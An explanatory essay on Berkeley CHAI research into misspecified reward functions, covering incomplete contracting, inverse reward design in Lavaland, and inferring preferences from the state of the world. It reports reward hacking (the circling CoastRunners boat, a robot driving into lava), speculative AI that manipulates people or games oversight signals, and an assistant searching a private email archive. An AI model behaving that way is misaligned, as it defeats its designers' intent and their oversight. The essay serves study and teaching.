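# Inverse reward design and related Berkeley research on misspecified objectives

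## Why reward functions, like contracts, are incomplete

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that works to keep AI systems beneficial to people and under human control. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Much of its early work concerns a problem that arises whenever someone specifies what an AI system should do.

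Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or course of action. The system looks for the behavior with the highest total reward. Rewards in CHAI's papers are mostly weighted sums of features, which are measured properties of a state such as "is grass": r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. A feature that the designer forgot has, in effect, a weight of zero.

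The true reward would capture what the designer wants in every situation, but nobody has written it down. The designer writes a proxy reward instead. A side effect is harm the system does because the proxy leaves something out. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The best-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes training an agent on the game's score, on the assumption that a high score meant a fast race. But the score came from hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing. DeepMind (2020) noted that circling was the optimal policy under that reward.

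One alternative to writing everything down is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a person's behavior. People make mistakes, so the inference usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β·V(a)), where V(a) is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 1, the person chooses an option about 2.7 times as often as one worth one unit less. At β = 0, the choice is random.

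Four papers apply these ideas to misspecified objectives. In *Inverse Reward Design* (NeurIPS 2017; announced in CHAI 2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues inferred the true reward from the proxy reward and the environment the designer wrote it for. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (ICLR 2019), Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues inferred what people want from the state they have left their surroundings in. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved under what conditions optimizing an incomplete objective does unlimited harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared reward functions with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (AIES 2019). Their comparison gives the general reason to expect gaps in any reward function, however careful its designer.

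### The contract nobody can write

Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, and the paper starts from a problem familiar in both fields. A principal hires an agent and wants the agent to act in the principal's interest. Ideally, they would sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts specify far less. Even "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves conditions unstated. Presumably the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

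Economists have a list of reasons for such holes, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give each one a counterpart in reward design.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The parties do not think of every circumstance | The designer does not either, and side effects follow |
| Cost of thinking and drafting | Covering a remote case costs more than it seems worth | Finding and coding the case takes too much engineering |
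| Terms that nobody can use | A court could not observe or verify the fact, or the parties cannot describe it unambiguously | No known learning technique can handle the reward |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to know more later and to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward |
| Planned completion by a third party | A judge fills the gap if a dispute arises | An outside party fills the gap later |
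| Strategic behavior | One party keeps quiet about a contingency to protect private information | The designer hides information from the learner on purpose, or a powerful system hides information to preserve its present reward |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. When better information is expected, an incomplete contract that can be revised may be better than a complete one written today. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think developers face the same choice when they decide whether to release a system now or wait until a better reward is possible. They admit that the row on strategic behavior translates least well, since designers do not negotiate terms with machines. But bounded rationality is enough to support the argument, because a designer has to overlook only one thing that matters. This leads to their main observation, that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine,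 predictable, and largely unavoidable."

### Paying less for what is easy to measure

If reward functions will always have gaps, the useful question is how to write a good incomplete one. Economists have worked on the equivalent question for contracts since the 1980s. The most directly applicable result comes from Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 studied an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

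Suppose a teacher divides her hours between test preparation and creative problem solving, and only test preparation affects scores. A bonus for each point makes an hour of test preparation worth more to her but doesn't change the value of an hour of problem solving, so she shifts time toward test preparation. The larger the bonus, the more time she shifts. A school that values both activities should therefore pay a smaller bonus than it would if only scores mattered, and a fixed salary with no bonus may be best. George Baker and two co-authors made a similar point in 1994 about repair shops, where mechanics who are paid per completed repair will find repairs that the car does not need.

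Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers constantly mistake several tasks for one. For example, "get coffee" really means "get coffee and avoid harming the people in the break room." The designer of a self-driving car can fairly reliably reward a fast, legal, crash-free trip, but has only poor measures of whether the car accommodates other drivers. A strong reward for speed would outweigh the unreliable reward for accommodating others. The car may drive better overall if the designer rewards speed less strongly than they could.

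Weakening the measurable reward helps an AI system only when its reward function has another term, however noisy, for the rest of what people want, as the car's does. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, out of conscience or habit or because she likes it, but a system that only maximizes reward has no such motives. If its reward has a single term, halving that term doesn't change which behavior scores highest. The boat's reward had no other term, so the boat would have gone on circling at half the points per target.

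When a contract doesn't settle what to do, someone must have the authority to decide. Ownership gives that authority, and joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose unwritten decisions matter more. If that is the agent, the principal should sell the agent the firm. An agent who pays a lump sum up front and keeps all the returns will want to choose the most productive action, provided the agent can afford the price and does not mind the risk. For an AI system, selling the firm would mean giving it the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes a more modest version. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the size of the network and its advertising revenue as well as for accurate tags, and penalized for bad publicity. The paper suggests that most of these added measures would probably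 have registered the damage when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas. This broader proxy is likely better, though revenue and publicity also leave out a lot.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" calls a system weakly strategic if it merely pursues a reward that differs from what people want, and strongly strategic if it could also rewrite that reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The paper's ideas for handling strongly strategic systems are only speculative. One draws on Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which education can signal ability because weaker applicants find it harder to obtain. A badly aligned system loses more than a well-aligned one when it lets a human override its choices, so readiness to seek human input might signal alignment. The paper acknowledges that a system could undermine this signal by asking often about decisions where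 it has little to lose and acting alone on the others.

### The vase

The paper's central example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box it delivers. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over.

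Now suppose the principal hires a person on the same terms, paid per box, with no mention of vases, and she walks around the vase. Her contract has the same gap as the robot's reward, but law and custom add implied terms to it. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job and reputation, or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the deal. The principal can count on her to respect reasonable obligations that he forgot to list, and she can count on outsiders not to impose unreasonable ones, such as finishing the work after he has locked her out. Without law and custom to supply these terms, signing an incomplete contract would be reckless.

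Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider programming the robot with the community's norms as hopeless as writing the complete contract, because the right way to treat the vase depends on the situation. The robot may have a deadline it can meet only by going through the vase, or the boxes may hold equipment for trauma patients. But the vase may also be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A human mover can work out, in each setting, how people would judge the act. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need a system with the same ability, one that can predict what a community would judge wrongful, whatever its norms, and count that against an action.

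They argue that this is a separate research program from learning preferences, which is what IRL does. Preferences belong to individuals, whereas a norm is a durable pattern in a group that arises from many people's interactions and does not reduce to what any of them wants. Norms may even shape preferences, since people often prefer an action because they expect others to approve of it. An IRL algorithm that observed the mover detouring around the vase might infer that she values vases, when all she values is her job. That inference would give the wrong prediction in a building where everyone regards the vase as trash.

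### Where the comparison strains

Human agents have their own interests, and much of contract theory is about inducing them to put the principal's interests first. An AI system has no interests before it is designed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede this but argue that a conflict arises anyway, as soon as a system runs on a reward that differs from what people want. This seems right as an account of behavior, since the boat had no interests before training and still spent its races in a lagoon.

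The comparison with human contracts is weaker in the vase example, because a human worker avoids breaking the vase mainly for reasons of her own, such as her wages, reputation and conscience. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" acknowledges that fines and firings "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context" and turns to the penalties that people internalize. Even very young children object when somebody breaks the rules of a game they have only just learned. The paper suggests a natural analog for AI, which is to assign a loss whenever the system predicts that people would condemn an action. This is a sensible proposal, but it adds another term to the reward function. Somebody has to specify that term and choose its weight, and predicted condemnation is itself a proxy for wrongdoing.

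Norms also conflict. With the sacred vase, the patients and the surgeons may condemn opposite actions, and predicting both reactions accurately does not determine whose should count. Communities can also be wrong about what they punish, and many have punished people for reporting abuses. The paper doesn't resolve these problems. It notes that people take hard cases to courts and lawyers, and it leaves open whether robots will need institutions of their own.

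### Contracts and norms for language models

Later papers have extended the comparison to large language models (LLMs). The most direct successor is *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Gillian Hadfield co-wrote. Developers commonly train an LLM using a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. (The standard formula for those choices is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1.) In this comparison, the reward model is the contract. It reflects human values only in the scenarios that designers or raters supplied, and it has gaps elsewhere. For example, long-winded answers can score well without helping anyone, and carefully built prompts can draw out harmful answers.

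Stanczak and colleagues want models to acquire "normative competence", so that a model would not, for instance, recommend an evening at a bar where alcohol is illegal. They report no experiments and deliberately leave out technical detail. Their use of contract theory is sometimes forced, as when they say an LLM implicitly accepts or rejects a contract, and count it as a rejection when its outputs fail to converge on what the user wanted. But they also see a danger in the metaphor that the 2018 paper did not address. If alignment is a contract to complete, the designer looks like the natural person to complete it, and the conflicts among everyone else get overlooked. They would rather have the affected communities help decide what the models optimize.

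Another way to fill gaps is to ask what the people affected would have agreed to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat rules as stored results of past bargains that take little computation to apply and are usually good enough. They argue that in unusual, high-stakes cases, the system should simulate a new bargain. The system picks the method with the best expected result, measured as the product of each party's gain minus a penalty for the reasoning required. They tested four models on 240 cases written for AI agents, half of them hard. Prompts to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases, while prompts to simulate bargaining were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Prompts to choose between the methods had high accuracy and used an intermediate amount.

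The accuracy figures deserve some suspicion because the right answers were defined by mutual benefit, which the bargaining prompt also instructs the model to maximize. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a $1.2 million bonus pool by searching the private email archive of a colleague it cannot reach, and the answer scored as correct is that it should. Many employers would infer the opposite term, that the assistant should not search the archive. An agent that acts on the consent it thinks people would give needs to judge that consent very accurately.

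The 2018 conjecture depends on whether a machine can predict a community's judgments, which is easier to test. For one country, it appears that a machine can. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of 555 combinations of everyday behavior and setting, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any participant did, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since they had to estimate the average while each participant gave a personal rating. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 estimated the rating for waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, but the participants' average was 7.72.

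Language models are much worse at judging how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models put the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given act correlated only weakly with the survey, at .23 to .33 depending on the model, and asking in the local language helped only modestly. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly of students, but GPT-5 hardly did better when the researchers asked it about students specifically. A robot that relied on this knowledge could easily misjudge how people in Algeria want a vase treated, even though it would do well in Ohio.

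Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also wanted the robot to read the norms of whatever community it finds itself in, not just rely on stored knowledge. Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, tested this in *Reading the Room* (2026) with 48 invented norms that no model could have seen in training, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A newcomer agent joined a group debating exam questions. Whenever its message broke the hidden norm, the others replied only "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding a component for inferring norms helped, though unevenly across norms and models.

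Wynn and colleagues also gave individual group members harmless quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm. The researchers then capped messages at 200 words and made the quirks more demanding, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in comparable experiments cut back on useless imitation when it takes more effort. The agents did not cut back, and even the strongest model in the study lost more than half of both its accuracy and its norm-following. These failures may not last, since the norms were artificial and the newcomer was a small model. For now, though, the agents imitate what group members do without telling apart which behavior the group will punish, as the box-moving example requires.

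Better prediction would not settle why an agent follows a norm. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward training can teach a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain outweighs and which training applies only when somebody notices the violation. The human mover may think this way too, but she may also believe that it is wrong to smash other people's things. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), researchers had LLM agents negotiate and then carry out contracts in ordinary language. The agents left out contingencies that they could easily have included, and they broke the contracts when that was convenient. The researchers concluded that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives, which courts and reputation already provide for people.

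## Inferring the true reward from the reward the designer wrote

*Inverse Reward Design* (IRD; Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy reward, the one the designer wrote, as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for. A sensible reading of a contract works in a similar way. When a buyer and seller agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, they have an ordinary week in mind, and the reading allows for that.

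The running example in "Inverse Reward Design" is Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she doesn't think to penalize it. After deployment, the robot encounters lava on the direct route to the target, and if it optimizes her reward as written, it drives in. But a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests, so the missing penalty is not evidence that Alice is indifferent to lava.

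### From the proxy to a posterior

IRD starts with the proxy that Alice wrote, the set of proxies she could have written, and a model of the training environment. It also needs a model of how the robot behaves under any given proxy, and a set of possible true rewards with a prior probability for each. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behavior in the training environment:

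P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of feature weights in the proxy, and w* is the list of weights in the true reward. M̃ is the training environment, an MDP without its reward function. φ̃ is the list of average feature totals the robot collects when it pursues the proxy in M̃, such as 12 squares of dirt and one of grass. The sum of these totals weighted by w*, written w*·φ̃, is the true value of the robot's behavior. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with proxies as the options and β measuring how well Alice chooses among them.

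Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

The posterior probability of a candidate true reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy. If no route in training touches lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero for every proxy Alice could write. The lava weight is multiplied by that zero, so it doesn't affect how likely Alice was to write this proxy, and the robot's posterior over lava weights is the same as its prior.

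The difficult step is a division that the symbol ∝ leaves out. To turn exp(β w*·φ̃) into a probability, the robot must divide it by a normalizing constant, Z̃(w*), which sums the same expression over every proxy that Alice could have written. The division matters because some candidate rewards assign a high value to any behavior. A candidate that gives ten extra points to every route assigns a high value to the behavior Alice's proxy produces, but it would do the same for any other proxy, so her choice is no evidence for it. Listeners make a similar comparison with speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them could have said so. In IRD the comparison takes a lot of computation, because there are infinitely many possible weights and each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do.

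Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans for each, and sums over the sample. The other compares the robot's behavior with all possible routes instead of with the behavior that other proxies would produce. The likelihood becomes

[exp(w*·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w*·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

where ξ is a route through the training environment and φ(ξ) its feature totals. This is the formula for IRL from β demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, then pretends that she demonstrated that behavior β times. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have. The substitution is natural, since IRD takes the proxy only as a statement about which behavior is good in training.

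### Planning for the worst case

The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that lava weights of -10, 0 and +10 are still equally likely after training. In deployment, the robot can take a detour worth 0 or a shortcut that saves 2 points but crosses one square of lava, so the shortcut is worth -8, +2 or +12. A robot that plans on the average takes the shortcut, because its average value is +2, while a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the shortcut could be worth -8.

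Averaging over the possible reward functions discards the uncertainty that IRD computes. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that planning on the average would not differ much in practice from optimizing the literal proxy. Worst-case planning uses the uncertainty, but it would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that, for all the robot can tell, the new terrain could be a magic carpet that leads straight to the target. Hadfield-Menell defended caution as a simple way to allow for catastrophes that the prior doesn't represent. Such caution is often sensible for a robot, but the belief that bad surprises matter more than good ones comes from the designer rather than the inference.

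Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at it failed completely because it had none. Adding the same number to the value of every route doesn't change which route is best, so the robot can't infer that number from the proxy, and each reward it samples from the posterior includes an arbitrary one. Suppose that in the lava example, the reward with a lava weight of 0 happens to include an extra -50. The shortcut is now worth -8, -48 or +12, and the detour 0, -50 or 0. The shortcut has the better worst case, -48 against -50, so the arbitrary number makes the robot drive into the lava.

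The remedy is to choose a reference point that every sampled reward must value equally and to measure all routes against it. If the reference is the detour, the shortcut's worst case is -8 again and the robot stays out of the lava, but if the reference is the shortcut, the detour's worst case is -12 and the robot drives in. The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure, and a person has to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting position, which makes an uncertain robot stay put, and the average feature totals from training, which make it look for familiar terrain. The training totals worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps.

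### Lavaland

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two versions, the robot received direct labels for the terrain. The first tested for side effects, and lava had its own label that never appeared in training. The second tested for reward hacking. It used two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot's posterior left it uncertain which sensor's reading Alice meant to reward, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

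Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot saw each square as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted it directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, or trained a classifier for those terrains and assigned the rewards to its output.

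The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. IRD with worst-case planning reduced both side effects and reward hacking compared with a robot that optimized the proxy literally. Its results with raw observations nearly matched those with terrain labels. Every method did worse with classifier features. The classifier has no category for lava, so on most maps it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. Its output is also not linear in the raw observations, which makes it harder to infer which rewards fit the training behavior.

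These results show that IRD can work, but the test conditions were favorable. The measure doesn't record whether caution led to longer routes or missed targets, and a robot that never moved would also have touched no lava. The researchers had chosen their planning method by comparing several on the two labeled versions. No person wrote any of the proxies, and in the labeled versions the researchers drew them at random.

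### Getting more information from the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that IRD fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. If Lavaland encoded terrain as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The planning required during inference also limits the method to small problems. The researchers expected the posterior to be most useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

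*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking the designer to choose between candidate rewards. In its example, Alice builds an assistant that buys flights. She penalizes price, sees it choose a $6 flight with a layover, adds a penalty for stops, and is satisfied when it picks a $7 nonstop. She never learns that her reward ignores overnight flights, which she dislikes. IRD can't learn this either, because her final proxy reveals only which flight is best. The active method offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one of which selects the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her preference for the $8 flight reveals her dislike of overnight flights. The method selects the question with the highest expected information about the true reward.

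In simulations, after as few as five answers, even small, randomly chosen questions led to better behavior in new environments than ordinary IRD did. Mindermann and colleagues also inferred nonlinear true rewards from questions about linear ones, and they reduced the computation needed for planning by working out behavior in advance for a pool of 100 proxies. However, their simulated designer followed exactly the error model used in the inference. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training, so it would give Alice's robot no new information about lava.

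*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments in which the designer's current reward might go wrong and shows them to her. In tests with simulated designers, it found better rewards than the original proxy. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the reward made a self-driving car crash. But such a search can only find environments that its simulator can produce, so someone still has to think of including hazards such as lava.

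Designers also struggle with the environments they have, since a change that fixes one often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment. They treat each proxy as independent evidence about the true reward, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of the IRD likelihoods. They tested this with 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost by not behaving optimally, by 69.8% in new environments.

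Applying IRD to the single reward as well didn't eliminate the gap. But the advantage shrank when each environment contained either very few of the relevant features or all of them. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer significant. The participants also had an easier job than real designers, because the researchers showed them the behavior their reward should produce.

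All these methods depend on what the robot assumes the designer could have chosen instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the larger, cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. IRD runs the same risk if it assumes Alice rejected thousands of proxies that she never considered.

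Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds, varying both the options available to the person and the options the robot assumed she had. Differences between the two sets usually didn't affect the robot's behavior. The worst failures came when the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, if every route she could show was long and crossed lava, but the robot assumed she could have shown shorter routes without lava, it inferred that she wanted long routes and lava. Average regret, measured against a robot that knew her real options, was 2.06 when the best option was unavailable to her and the two sets only partly overlapped, and 0.23 when the robot's set included all her options.

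They therefore suggest that the robot assume a large set of options. This is a reasonable default, but it would not help the shopper, because the robot already assumes that she had more options than she did. She noticed only one packet, so her choice can still be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had.

### How people write rewards

IRD assumes that designers get the behavior right in the environments they test and may get it wrong elsewhere. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) provides some support. For all eight self-driving publications whose reward design process was explained, researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the behavior looked satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this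 way.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid world. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Twenty-five participants wrote rewards that produced the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry and keep collecting those points.

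Booth and colleagues see this as support for IRD, and the example shows why. IRD infers that the participant wanted the correct behavior if it takes the easy layout as the training environment, because the reward produced that behavior there. If it takes the hard layout instead, it infers that the participant wanted a hungry agent. The method therefore needs an accurate record of where the designer tested the reward, which trial and error may not provide.

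The study also shows a weakness in IRD's model of the designer. Five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layout. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state seemed, and fewer than a third mentioned how rewards would add up over time, even though the agent maximizes that total. Such mistakes tend to go in the same direction, whereas IRD treats a designer's errors as random noise around good choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left systematic errors for future work. A better model could correct for designers' tendency to rate states one at a time.

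### Inferring the objectives of language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply similar Bayesian inference to language models. They start with a model and a version of it made less toxic by reinforcement learning. Both models continue the same prompts, and they assume that the detoxified model's objective tends to favor its own continuation over the original's. They represent the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representation of the text, and infer a posterior over the weights, which they update with five batches of data.

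With an 8-billion-parameter model, the posterior mean ranked the detoxified continuation higher about 77% of the time. Bou and colleagues then used inferred rewards to train a smaller model. After one batch, the reward was still so uncertain that training on it led to reward hacking, and the model avoided toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original toxicity classifier did, and the text stayed coherent.

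The posterior's uncertainty was itself useful. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones much better than a toxicity score did. Variance also closely tracked distance from the training data. This relationship is partly a consequence of using a linear model, and it is also what makes lava stand out in Lavaland.

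Bou and colleagues mistakenly describe IRD as returning a single reward estimate, when it returns a posterior over rewards. The real difference is that *The Alignment Auditor* infers what a trained model is optimizing, while IRD infers what the designer wanted. If the toxicity classifier wrongly penalized a dialect, a perfect audit would recover that penalty as part of the model's objective. IRD would leave open whether the designer intended the penalty, provided the dialect was missing from training.

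Other recent methods produce reward functions, whereas IRD starts from one. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write a reward as code from expert demonstrations, so that people can inspect it. *RDA* (2026) treats reward design as finding a reward that makes an agent follow a given instruction. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) is closer to the active version of IRD because it keeps a region of acceptable weights and narrows it through questions about preferences.

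Applying IRD itself to a language model would mean treating the written rubric or reward model as the evidence and the training prompts as the environment. Computing the normalizing constant would then require training the model on many other rubrics, one run for each. The approximation by demonstrations would avoid this by using the trained model's outputs on its training prompts as the demonstrations. In practice this would look much like *The Alignment Auditor*, but the posterior would describe what the designer wanted, and the model would have reason to be cautious, or to ask, when a prompt was unlike any in training.

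## Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Alice's robot can't learn anything about lava from IRD, because lava played no part in her tests. For many other omissions, the robot can find evidence in the place where it starts work, because people have usually lived there for some time and arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed using that arrangement to infer what the written reward leaves out.

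In the main example of "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it. To see how strong this evidence can be, consider a simplified version in which Alice has crossed the room five times. If she is indifferent to the vase, she hits it with probability 1/2 on each trip, and if she is careful, with probability 1/100. The vase survives with probability (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.031 in the first case and (99/100)⁵ ≈ 0.951 in the second. A robot that started with even odds should now be about 97% sure that she is careful, since 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.031) ≈ 0.97.

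If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it survives with probability 1 whether or not she cares about it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact. An intact vase is evidence of her preferences only if keeping it intact took some effort. Dust on the vase is weak evidence for the same reason. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that a vase gets dusty under almost any reward Alice might have.

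### Summing over possible pasts

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) applies this reasoning to many features at once. The robot observes a state s₀ and assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps, none of which it saw. It knows how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. Each candidate list of feature weights, θ, therefore gives a probability to every path τ that she could have taken. The probability of the observed state is the sum over all the paths that end in it:

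p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), for all τ that end in s₀

In the simplified example, this sum is 0.031 for an indifferent Alice and 0.951 for a careful one. RLSP looks for the θ that best explains s₀, with a prior that favors small weights. It starts with a guess and improves it step by step, following the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last term is the ordinary IRL gradient, the change in the weights that would make one path more likely. If actions have predictable results, it equals the feature totals along that path minus the totals Alice would be expected to collect from the same starting point under θ. RLSP averages these gradients over all the pasts that could have led to s₀, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

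Suppose the current guess is that Alice is indifferent, and the feature "vase broken" is counted once, after the fifth trip. Its total is 0 in every past consistent with the intact vase, but the expected total for an indifferent Alice is 0.969. The difference is -0.969, so the weight on broken vases goes down. Once the guess implies that Alice is careful, the difference is only -0.049, and the prior keeps the weight from falling much further. For the vase in the corner, both totals are 0, so the weight doesn't change.

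The robot then combines what it has inferred with what Alice asked for:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_spec is the specified reward, and λ sets its weight. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a simple heuristic. The 2019 paper also tested a Bayesian alternative, a prior centered on the specified reward. This prior assumes that Alice was already pursuing roughly what she now asks for, which is questionable because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. The two methods performed about equally well, though the sum was perhaps slightly more robust.

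### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a robot that followed the specified reward literally and with two methods that penalize change. The deviation penalty subtracts reward for any difference between the current features and those of s₀. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. The table shows which methods produced the desired behavior.

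| Test | Literal reward | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In one test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was in the initial state, s₀. In the apple test, the specified reward was zero everywhere, and the only clue to Alice's preferences was a basket that held two apples. The robot using RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more.

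In the battery tests, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and Alice has already used one of her two. The easy version rewards the robot for keeping the train running and for reaching the door, while the hard version rewards it only for reaching the door. Both penalties treat using the second battery as damage. RLSP inferred that using the first battery had been worthwhile and delivered the second to the train.

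The far-away vase test repeats the corner case from the simplified example, but with the vase on the robot's route. RLSP gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot broke it. The penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

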